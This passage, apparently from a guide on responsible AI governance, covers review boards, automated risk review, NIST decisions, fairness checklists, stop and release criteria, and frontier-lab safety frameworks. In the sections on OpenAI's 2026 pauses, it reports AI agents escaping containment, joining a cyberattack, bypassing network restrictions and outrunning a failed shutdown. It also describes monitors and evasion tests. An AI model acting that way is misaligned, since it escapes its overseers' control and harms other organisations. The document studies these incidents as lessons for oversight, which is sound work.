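Microsoft reviews high-impact AI projects through a management programme run by its central Office of Responsible AI. A project goes to review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The first criterion would probably apply to the loan model. An example of the third is computer vision in public spaces that could discourage people from assembling.

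Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a review team with backgrounds including engineering, cybersecurity, product management, law, social science and user research. Specialists from elsewhere in the company, in subjects such as human rights and privacy, join the team on a Sensitive Uses Panel. This group is much broader than the lender's budget committee.

A review ends with requirements for the product, which often go beyond the company's general standard. One reviewed product was Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The reviewers and the product team identified the risk that the tool would write conclusions that the radiologist's findings didn't support. To meet the requirements, the team left the feature off by default and prevented anyone from filing a draft in a patient's record until the radiologist had reviewed and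 signed it.

Microsoft then tested the tool with more than 100 radiologists, who produced 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. Microsoft presents this as a success, and it may well be one, but acceptance rates alone can't show whether the drafts were good, because a radiologist who relied too heavily on the tool would also accept its drafts unchanged. In the same report, Microsoft names over-reliance on AI output as a common concern in its health reviews.

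Microsoft handled about 450 cases in the year to June 2026. Over 30% involved AI agents or similar autonomous tools. Nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers, and about a tenth of these, or roughly thirteen cases, were in financial services. Models like the lender's are therefore a small part of the work.

These figures count submissions and don't show how many projects the reviewers refused. Microsoft claims to have declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. For example, its president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a low one might mean that the reviewers are timid or that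 teams drop their worst ideas before submitting them.

Some decisions can be made before a project comes up for review. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft lists "restricted uses", which its Office of Responsible AI defines and updates. With these restrictions in place, reviewers do not have to repeat the same argument with every new team. The company's responsible AI council oversees the whole programme, so senior management can presumably overrule the reviewers in a serious dispute.

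### Meta's automated risk review

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reached an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2012 over its handling of personal data. Current and former employees told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that products had to pass privacy reviews as a result. Meta's management later began automating these reviews.

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) draws on internal documents and interviews with current and former staff. Human risk assessors at Meta previously had to approve a new feature before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some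 projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides which projects get it. The documents put the share of automated assessments at up to 90%.

The most important change is that a team no longer always needs approval from an outside assessor before it launches. The team now confirms its own compliance and decides whether its project is unusual enough to need a human reviewer. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily judge them on privacy. It does judge product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

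Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping human expertise for novel and complex issues, and auditing the automated decisions. The internal documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are hard to describe as low-risk. The company's Irish headquarters would continue to make decisions about products and data in the European Union.

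There are good arguments for some automation. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, said that automated flags could reduce duplicated work and that people can only do so much in a given time, though she wanted human checks on the system. Krieger also saw room to streamline the reviews, but objected to taking it too far.

Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, explained that technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number of jobs cut at more than 100.

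Meta published its own account the following March. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) writes that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that in most cases AI does "a first pass". Experts double-check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. The goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti claims that the results are better, but he does not say how often the experts overturn the AI's first pass or how many problems it misses, so the claim is hard to assess. He also describes a larger role for experts than the 2025 slide did. Either the process changed or the two accounts emphasise different parts of it.

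The system scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code, which may be an improvement. A questionnaire contains only what the team chose to say, whereas a tool that also examined the lender's code could detect that a model described as "for sorting a queue" was using postcode.

Automation also changes whom a reformer needs to persuade. Protti says that people still write the system's rules. An engineer who persuades an assessor to take a concern seriously affects one review, but persuading the rule writers could get her question asked of thousands of projects. She may find it harder to learn who they are.

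### The decision to proceed in the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations of all kinds. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out what a system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong, which is close to what this section calls scoping.

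Under the framework, an organisation decides at two points whether to proceed. After mapping, it should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Later, under the manage function, it determines whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether development or deployment should continue. The early decision is more valuable to reformers because a project rejected then takes up only a few weeks of meetings, whereas stopping one after a year of building means telling an executive that the money is gone.

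NIST places responsibility for decisions about AI risk on an organisation's executive leadership, but lets each organisation decide who reviews projects and whether reviewers can veto them. A company can therefore follow the framework whether its approval process is strong or weak. Practitioners can still use the framework to press for reform. Microsoft says that it aligns its work with the framework's four functions, and an employee at any company that says this can ask where it records the go/no-go decision that follows mapping, and who made the last one. Asking this is less confrontational than requesting a new committee, and if there is no record, the employee has evidence of a gap in the process.

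### Fairness checklists and the box-ticking problem

A checklist is probably the easiest way to bring ethical questions into scoping, and the most common objection is that people will tick the boxes without thinking. Michael Madaio, Luke Stark and colleagues addressed this objection in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). Companies had begun to publish ethics checklists, and the researchers worried that teams would misuse any list that did not fit their needs, so they worked with 48 practitioners to design one for fairness. It has items for each stage from first envisioning a system to changing it after launch.

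The practitioners shared the worry about box-ticking, but they also saw uses for a checklist other than catching errors. It could turn improvised work into a regular process. It could also support the one person on a team who kept raising fairness, because she could point to an item on the company's list instead of only her own opinion. The lender's data scientist wants her question on the form for much the same reason. The study relied on what practitioners expected a checklist to do, so it cannot show that products became fairer.

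*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), by Jingya Chen and three of the four authors, examines how 13 practitioners from seven organisations would adapt a fairness checklist to their own products. A general item such as "identify the groups who may be harmed" is of little use until somebody decides which groups matter for a particular product, such as a speech recogniser. Making these decisions took extra work and exposed disagreements about values that the general wording had hidden, but it also helped teams develop a shared language for talking about fairness. There was also tension over who should own the adapted list.

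This partly answers the objection. It is hard to rewrite an item for your own product without thinking about it, so adapting the items may do more good than ticking them off. But a team that can rewrite a question can also make it easier to answer, which is a good reason to have someone outside the team approve the changes. Thirteen people are too few to show what usually happens, and most of the researchers had helped to create the kind of tool they were studying. Deng and colleagues still find practitioners in recent studies worrying that documentation will become a compliance exercise.

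Meta's system adds to this problem, because the AI can fill in key parts of the documentation before the team starts. Protti says that experts often used to spend hours gathering information and completing standard forms. Little is lost by automating most of that work, but if the lender bought such a tool, it could write a plausible answer to "which alternatives did the team reject?" for a team that had never considered any. Letting the software fill in the factual fields and leave that one blank would be sensible.

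## Rules for stopping a project

Reviewers approve a project based on what its team knows at the time. The lender's budget committee might approve the loan model because the team says the repayment records are accurate and staff will eventually read every application. If either claim turns out to be false two months later, the approval still stands, and the team will probably carry on unless somebody has a way to stop it.

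A stop criterion is a condition, agreed in advance, for halting a project. The data scientist in the planning workshops wanted one when he asked for an instant "stop project" rule. Such a rule needs to be detailed. If the lender's rule were only "stop if the model is unfair", colleagues could argue for weeks about whether the model was unfair while it kept ranking people.

### The parts of a stop criterion

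A usable rule has six parts. Suppose the lender is trying out its model in one region. Its rule might look like this:

| Part | A possible rule for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Trigger | In a test on past borrowers, the model puts reliable payers from one neighbourhood in the bottom half of the list at least 1.5 times as often as other reliable payers |
| Standard of evidence | One test on at least 1,000 borrowers, with no need to find the cause first |
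| Who may invoke it | Anyone on the team or in customer service |
| What halts at once | The ranking; staff go back to reading applications in order of arrival |
| Who reviews it, and how fast | A fair-lending lawyer and a data scientist from another team, within five working days |
| What allows a restart | Both reviewers sign a note that explains the fault and shows that the model now passes the test |

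The rule should also cover what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. If the project restarts automatically, a manager who wants it to continue only has to keep the reviewers busy for a week. Keeping the project halted until the review is done gives the manager a reason to give the reviewers time to finish.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that favours stopping when the evidence is uncertain. The company, which makes ChatGPT, uses automated monitors to watch its most capable models during training. If a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At most companies, by contrast, a project in practice continues until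 somebody proves that it should stop.

A stop criterion can take effect at any time, whereas a veto works only when a project reaches an approval gate. The criterion also applies to whoever is doing the work, unlike one engineer's refusal.

A good stop criterion normally leads to a temporary pause, followed by a review that ends in a restart or a permanent cancellation. In late September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), cancelled a planned release.

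Governments have encouraged AI companies to agree beforehand on conditions for stopping a project. The UK government's 2023 guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, suggests that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are missing.

### The argument for an instant stop

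The argument for letting practitioners halt a project immediately has three premises:

- Harm costs more to deal with the later a company discovers it.
- Managers tend to keep funding a project because of what they have already spent on it.
- The people closest to the work see harm first.

Each of the three premises is partly true. If all three are true, a company that waits for its managers to act will usually stop a project too late, so it should let the people doing the work stop it.

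*Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka, 2024) argues that problems are often less harmful and easier to mitigate when teams catch them early. It cites products and datasets that their makers eventually withdrew, such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot and facial emotion recognition software. It also argues that developing a poorly founded idea for decades and then withdrawing it is far more expensive than catching the flaw early.

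These are examples, and nobody measured what an earlier stop would have saved. Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence that faults generally took more effort to fix the longer they had gone unnoticed, contrary to what many engineers assume. But a harmful product can also affect more people the longer it is in use. If the lender's model wrongly ranks 50 people a day near the bottom, it will have misranked 5,000 after 100 days, even if the repair takes no longer than it would have on the first day. The premise is therefore strongest for products already in use or on trial, and weaker for a model that exists only on a data scientist's computer, where a week's delay may harm nobody.

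Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing course of action "escalation of commitment". In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Students who learned that the part they had picked had done badly gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited someone else's bad choice. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people escalated less if they had set a minimum target beforehand, which fairly directly supports agreeing on a stop criterion before the work begins.

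Product managers have used the same idea for decades. In the "stage-gate" method, which Robert Cooper developed, managers decide at a "gate" after each stage of work whether to continue a project, hold it, send it back or kill it. "Kill criteria" are the conditions for ending it, such as a sales forecast below some minimum. Cooper himself complained that many companies rarely killed projects at their gates. Writing down the criteria evidently isn't enough if the same managers can overlook them.

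This research is mostly about projects that are losing money, but a harmful project may be making a lot of it. If the loan model raises profits by turning away good borrowers from one neighbourhood, the head of lending can want to keep it without any psychological bias. Finishing a nearly complete project can also be sensible, because the money already spent is gone either way and the remaining cost is small. A stop criterion should be about harm to people, and the lender should keep it separate from any budget rule.

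In Toyota's factories, the people closest to the work can raise the alarm. A worker who notices a defect pulls the andon cord, which calls a team leader. The line stops only if the two of them cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. This allows a quick review before an expensive stop, without waiting for a manager to learn of the defect from a report.

Offshore oil companies go further, because US rules require them to give everyone working on a facility the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The person in overall charge decides when the danger is gone and work can resume, and must put that decision in writing. People do not always use their authority to stop work. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig had it when the well blew out in 2010, and a federal investigation listed the failure to stop the job among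 the contributing causes.

A loose bolt is also easier to recognise than an unfair ranking, and the people who build a model may have little contact with the people it affects. Hundt and colleagues cite surveillance drones that were meant to make landscaping crews more productive but were so loud and disruptive that productivity fell. The crews presumably noticed this well before the drones' designers did. Hundt and colleagues also describe a "culture of modularity", in which people who each build one piece of a system regard the system's harms as out of scope or somebody else's responsibility. At the lender, data scientists and customer service staff will notice different problems, so both should be able to invoke the rule.

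Together, the three premises justify letting many people start a quick pause. They give much less support to letting any one of those people end a project, because the first person to see a problem may still be wrong about it.

### How often would a stop be right?

Even staff who are good at telling harmful projects from harmless ones could stop more harmless projects than harmful ones if most projects are harmless. Suppose a company has 200 projects, of which 10 would do serious harm if they continued. Staff flag 80% of the harmful projects and mistakenly flag 10% of the other 190. If every flagged project is stopped, the company stops 8 harmful projects and 19 harmless ones, so only 8 of the 27 stops, or about 30%, are right.

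Whether a 30% chance of harm justifies stopping a project depends on how large the harm would be compared with the gain from continuing. Let B be the gain from continuing a harmless project, H the loss from continuing a harmful one, and p the chance that a flagged project is harmful. On average, continuing is worth (1 − p)B − pH and cancelling is worth zero, so cancelling is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p is greater than B/(B + H).

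If the harm is nine times the gain (H = 9B), the threshold is 1/10. The 30% chance is above this, so the company should cancel a flagged project if its only other option is to continue. If the harm equals the gain (H = B), the threshold is 1/2 and the company should continue.

The company usually has a third option, which is to pause the project and find out more. Suppose a pause with a review costs 5% of B for each project. A perfect review would restart the 19 harmless projects and cancel the 8 harmful ones. A more realistic review might wrongly cancel 2 of the harmless projects and let 1 of the harmful ones through. The table gives the total result for all 27 projects:

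| What the company does with the 27 flagged projects | If H = 9B | If H = B |
|---|---|---|
| Continues them all | −53B | +11B |
| Cancels them all | 0 | 0 |
| Pauses them for a perfect review | +17.65B | +17.65B |
| Pauses them for a review that makes those three mistakes | +6.65B | +14.65B |

The pause is better in both columns, even with the imperfect review. It also allows people to act before the company settles how bad the harm is, which is useful because people at the company are likely to disagree about that. The real advantage could be larger, since a team may be able to fix a harmful project during the pause.

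Pausing is not always the best option. When H = B, even a perfect review is worthwhile only if the loss from the pause is less than about 30% of B per project. A two-week delay could easily cause a greater loss for a tax product that has to launch before the filing deadline. If the review drags on for months, the pause effectively cancels the project.

Deciding who estimates the harm, H, is harder. The lender receives most of the benefit, B, while rejected applicants bear most of the harm. A lender that counts only possible fines and bad publicity might estimate H at about B and let the model run. If it also counted what a refused loan costs a family, it might estimate H at 9B for the same model and test results. The rule should therefore specify in advance whose losses count, because a manager with a launch date is unlikely to choose the larger estimate during a dispute over whether to stop.

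With 19 mistaken stops, people who invoke the rule will be wrong more often than right, which is acceptable as long as everybody expects it. If managers treat false alarms as embarrassments or retaliate against the people who raise them, staff will flag fewer projects. If they flagged only 40% of the harmful projects, 6 of the 10 would continue unnoticed.

### DataKind's abandoned project

DataKind is a nonprofit that provides other nonprofits with volunteer data scientists. One volunteer team was building an algorithm for a partner that believed it was clearly entitled to use a dataset. Afua Bruce, DataKind's chief program officer, writes that the volunteers discovered only later that they didn't have enough information about how the partner had obtained the data. They therefore couldn't confirm that the people in it had agreed to let another organisation use it.

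The volunteers stopped developing the algorithm and discussed what had gone wrong. They then asked the partner for more information about the source. The answers were insufficient, and DataKind ended the project.

This case followed the sequence that the arithmetic supports: a pause, then questions, then a decision. The pause did little harm and gave the partner a fair chance to supply the missing records. The question was also unusually easy to review, because it depended only on whether anyone could document where the data came from. This would be a reasonable choice for a reformer who wants to start with one stop criterion. At the lender, the rule might be that work stops if the team cannot show within ten days that it may lawfully use a dataset.

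DataKind already had regular ethics checks during its projects, but Bruce does not mention a written criterion for stopping that this project met. The volunteers seem to have used their judgement, and the organisation supported them. DataKind refined its checkpoints as a result, though Bruce does not identify who proposed the change.

Stopping was probably easier at DataKind than it would be at the lender, because the volunteers' salaries did not depend on the project and no investors were waiting for a launch. Bruce acknowledges that not completing a project also has risks, since the partner's work was meant to do some good. Her account is the organisation's own, and the partner might describe what happened differently.

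### Regular checks in AI and robotics

Hundt and colleagues propose a way to make such checks part of ordinary development. They adapt Scrum, the most common form of "agile" software development, in which a team works in "sprints" of roughly two to four weeks. At the end of a sprint, the team demonstrates what it has built, discusses how to work better, and plans the next sprint. Hundt and colleagues would add questions about equity and rights to this cycle, including "gating questions" that a team has to address before it moves on, and would bring people from affected groups onto the design team.

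The choice of when to pause a project and when to stop it goes back to research by Hundt and others on a robot that sorted pictures of people's faces. When told to pick out the criminal, the robot chose someone, and its choices showed racial and gender bias. In 2022 the researchers recommended pausing, reworking or even winding down robot projects that produce such harmful outcomes until their makers can prove them safe, effective and just.

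This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to restart. It also allows for projects that should never restart. Balancing the robot's choices across racial groups would not help, because nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is a criminal. Hundt and colleagues say that the robot should refuse the task. If a reviewer concludes that a project's task should likewise be refused, the team should cancel the project, because working through more fixes would waste its time.

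The proposal's main attraction is that teams already hold these meetings. But a problem that appears on the second day of a four-week sprint could wait almost a month for the next meeting, so a product in use still needs a rule that somebody can invoke between meetings. Experts in universities and industry have given feedback on the proposal, which is some reason to think it workable, but only a trial could show that teams stop more harmful projects. Hundt and colleagues themselves warn that few team members, managers or executives are adequately equipped or motivated to consider these issues.

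### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's recent pauses show how pressure affects a stop rule. Management decided on them after security failures, and they were not a reform that practitioners had campaigned for.

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It also stopped many other jobs and reviewed them one by one to decide which could safely resume. In August, OpenAI reported that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. At the start of September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had also paused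 some training.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it manually.

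The August rule gave teams half an hour. If the rule covered this kind of alert, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours, a month after publishing it. The trigger worked and people knew about the problem almost at once, but the halt did not work. The lender could have the same problem if its rule let a customer service employee stop the ranking but the only person who knew how to turn it off was on holiday.

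OpenAI first stopped the run in which the model reached the live internet. It then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools, according to its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company had assumed in its safety argument that the model could not reach the live internet. Finding that such an assumption is false is a good general trigger for stopping a project, because the reviewer's approval depended on it.

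OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts the decision on 25 September, a few hours after the company disclosed other incidents. OpenAI may have stopped the affected run on the 20th and the rest later. The discrepancy matters for judging the rule because a wider pause that began on the 25th would have come five days after the escape.

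OpenAI has described this as the company's decision and has not said who made it. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Employees on the alerted teams could therefore probably halt a single run, but pausing all frontier training most likely needed the leaders' agreement. Reformers at other companies may find this division of authority easier to negotiate than a general right to stop any work.

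OpenAI set fairly specific conditions for restarting. It would first confirm that the gap was closed and carry out more "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to break a system's defences. It would not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a fresh run instead. OpenAI also told the Associated Press that it would resume only when "confident" in its additional safeguards, a much weaker condition because nobody outside the company can check it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run of this type continues.

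Even a careful decision to restart a project can be wrong. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concluded from the September escape that the improvements made after the first pause were not enough. OpenAI did at least stop again because of the second failure, and said it expected to "hit pause" in future as well.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system the company has since built for stopping its models. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and it is designed to halt output if it breaks down. This addresses the fault that left the agent running in September. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide, which still depends on the rule and on whether they feel free to use it.

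### Practising a stop

A company can rehearse an emergency to find out whether its staff would know what to do. In *Data Ethics Emergency Drill*, Hanschke, Rees and colleagues (2024) developed a role-play for data scientists that works like a fire drill. The team joins an online meeting about a fictional but plausible emergency involving its own products, such as evidence that an algorithm already in use is biased against a group of people. Team members have to decide what to do and whom to contact, using only the procedures and tools their company already has.

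Before each drill, the researcher and team members wrote the scenario in a workshop. One of these team members then joined the drill as a "mole" who knew the story. The researchers wanted urgent problems with no easy answer, so that people would talk about concrete actions instead of general principles.

The researchers ran three drills with two data science teams in the UK. Two were at a large company with more than 50 data practitioners, and the third was at a small language-processing services firm with three data practitioners. Each drill had four to six participants, nearly all of them technical staff. The researchers surveyed participants afterwards and interviewed some 9 to 15 months later.

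Hanschke and colleagues report that practitioners could apply lessons from the role-play to real situations, and that the drills opened up conversations about ethics and values. The late interviews are a strength, because many workshop studies end with the workshop. But the participants were describing their own behaviour, and the study did not compare them with teams that had not done a drill. Both teams volunteered because they were interested in responsible AI, and their managers agreed to give them the time. Three of the researchers worked in data science at an insurer, LV= General Insurance, and had helped design early drafts of the drill, although they took no part in analysing the results. The insurer also sponsored *This is a Drill* (2025), a doctoral thesis that extended the evaluation to three teams and five rounds.

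For a reformer, the drill may be most useful as a way to get a stop criterion in the first place. The lender's data scientist could ask for an hour of her team's time, present a scenario in which the model has been ranking good applicants from one neighbourhood too low since Monday, and see how long it takes anyone to work out who is allowed to turn it off. She could do this instead of spending months arguing that the company needs a criterion.

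## Conditions for release

The lender's stop criterion works only if somebody runs the test. If nobody does, the ranking continues, and the applicants at the bottom have no way of knowing they have reason to complain.

A release criterion is a condition that a team must show has been met before its product reaches users. It requires evidence that the product is acceptable, which reverses the burden of proof under a stop criterion, where someone must show harm. This matters most when there is no evidence either way, as often happens with a new product. If a test has not been run, the project can continue under a stop criterion but cannot launch under a release criterion. The people who want to launch therefore need the result of a fairness test, so the data scientist who worries about postcodes no longer has to find spare hours to run it.

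The criterion also delays harmless products. Since no team can prove that its product will never hurt anyone, the criterion has to specify how much evidence is enough.

### Thresholds, procedures and safety cases

Suppose the lender builds a chatbot for borrowers who have fallen behind on repayments. Managers could set a numerical threshold for launch, such as dangerous advice in fewer than 0.1% of conversations. They could instead require the team to complete a procedure first, in which a debt adviser from outside the team spends a week trying to get bad answers out of the chatbot and the team responds to each one in writing. Or they could ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

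A threshold is hard to dispute once the results are in, but it covers only what the test measures. A procedure is probably the easiest of these conditions for a reformer to obtain, and also the easiest for a team to complete without changing anything. If the adviser finds forty bad answers, the team can reply to each one and still launch without fixing any.

A safety case can combine different kinds of evidence. The lender's safety case might claim that a borrower in crisis will always reach a person, and support this with test results, the design of the button that transfers the conversation, and records of how quickly staff answer. Writing the argument down may expose an assumption that no test of the chatbot would reveal, such as the assumption that someone is on duty at night. But a safety case is also written to persuade, usually by people who want the launch, so it needs a reviewer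 with the time and standing to look for flaws.

### Making "no dangerous advice" testable

The first draft of a criterion for the chatbot might be "the model must not give dangerous advice". Everybody can agree to this because it commits nobody to anything. The team still has to decide what counts as dangerous, in which conversations, in whose judgement, and how often is too often. A testable version might read:

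Before launch, the chatbot answers 3,000 messages chosen at random from those that borrowers in arrears sent to customer service last year, with at most one per borrower. Two debt advisers who do not report to the product manager read every answer. An answer fails if either adviser thinks it ignores a sign that the borrower may harm themselves, or thinks following it would probably leave the borrower deeper in debt. The chatbot may launch only if no answer fails.

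People can object to every choice in this paragraph, but they can raise specific objections before the launch. The test is also practical, since each adviser needs 100 hours at two minutes an answer.

The figure of 3,000 comes from a short calculation. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in a fraction p of conversations. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

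(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The lender can claim a failure rate under 1% after 300 trials without a failure, and a rate under 0.1% after about 3,000. If the rule allowed one failure, the bound would be about 4.7/n, and claiming a rate under 0.1% would take about 4,750 trials.

A zero-failure test is hard to pass. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would still fail at least once in 3,000 trials about 78% of the time. If the team then patches the one bad answer and retests with new messages until the chatbot passes, the pass is much weaker evidence that the chatbot is within the limit. A chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten if the patches don't change its failure rate. The team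 should therefore report how many times it ran the test.

### What a clean test leaves out

The bound applies only to conversations like the ones in the sample. If 150 of the 3,000 messages were in Spanish, the lender can claim only that the chatbot fails Spanish speakers less than 2% of the time. Rewording the same 100 messages thirty times would produce 3,000 trials, but they would be far from independent. Last year's borrowers were writing to a person, and people may tell a chatbot different things or try to trick it.

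Even if the test is representative, the lender still has to make a value judgment about what failure rate is acceptable. If the chatbot handles 50,000 conversations a month, a failure rate just under 0.1% means that nearly 50 borrowers a month get dangerous advice.

Other harms don't appear in the answers, so testing the answers misses them. For example, a borrower who used to phone customer service might have heard about a hardship scheme from a sympathetic clerk. Now the same borrower types a question, gets a correct answer, and is worse off because they never learn of the scheme.

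AI developers have the same problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks and made available for limited internal use. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This is a good argument for releasing a product in stages and updating the criteria for each stage to include what the previous one revealed.

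### Who sets, judges and waives the rules

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies. The developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models have written their own rules. OpenAI set out its current rules on 18 November 2026, and the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes them in detail. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July.

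| | ISO/IEC 42001 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion | The company that wants the certificate | Management | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the policy; the board approves it |
| Who judges whether a product meets it | The company's own staff; the auditor checks the process | A safety review, which the internal Safety Advisory Group may check | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
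| Who can waive it | Managers with authority to accept the remaining risk | Company leaders, who can reject the advisory group's advice, though a board committee can halt a release | The same two officers, who decide whether the benefits justify the risks; some cases need board approval |
| Who began it | A standards committee, then the managers who adopt it | Research leaders, after a security failure | Management |

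The ISO standard is an example of a completed procedure. Its controls require a company to assess how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, define how it will test the system and against what criteria, and make sure before deployment that the system meets the requirements in its deployment plan. The company writes the criteria itself, so the lender could comply whether it allowed 0.1% or 5% of answers to be dangerous. A company can also leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. The standard can still help a reformer, because a company that wants the certificate needs written release criteria, and the reformer could draft them.

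### OpenAI's reviews

According to 日本時事新聞, a frontier model at OpenAI must pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to employee use, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. Before employees can use the model, the company tests whether it behaves as its developers intend and how easily monitors can catch it when it doesn't. Some of these tests check for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions, and others replay records of real coding work. OpenAI regards the move to employee use as a large change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and examines the alerts the model set off during employee use.

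OpenAI also uses thresholds, but to determine how much protection a model needs, not whether it may be released. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Because of this rating, stronger safeguards were required.

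Whether the safeguards are sufficient is a matter of judgement. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework reverses the burden of proof in one respect, since OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The company also records why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Each condition could serve as a stop criterion after launch.

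This record has some features of a safety case. In September, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

The board committee seems to use its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's nonprofit oversight, quotes courtroom testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". In November OpenAI also began a pilot in which four outside organisations will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Outside assessors should make it harder to present weak evidence as strong, which is valuable when release depends on a judgement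 rather than a number.

Managers led the public part of this change. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the chief scientist and a vice president of research presented the new requirements to reporters in August, after OpenAI's agents escaped in July. Employees may well have pressed for the same changes in private.

### Anthropic's policy

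Anthropic's original 2023 policy was close to a strict release criterion. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy in February.

Under the current version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether, and why, it believes that the benefits of its models justify their risks. Employees comment on the draft, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about the report and any deployment plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the report and the employees' comments after that decision. They must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead depends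 heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

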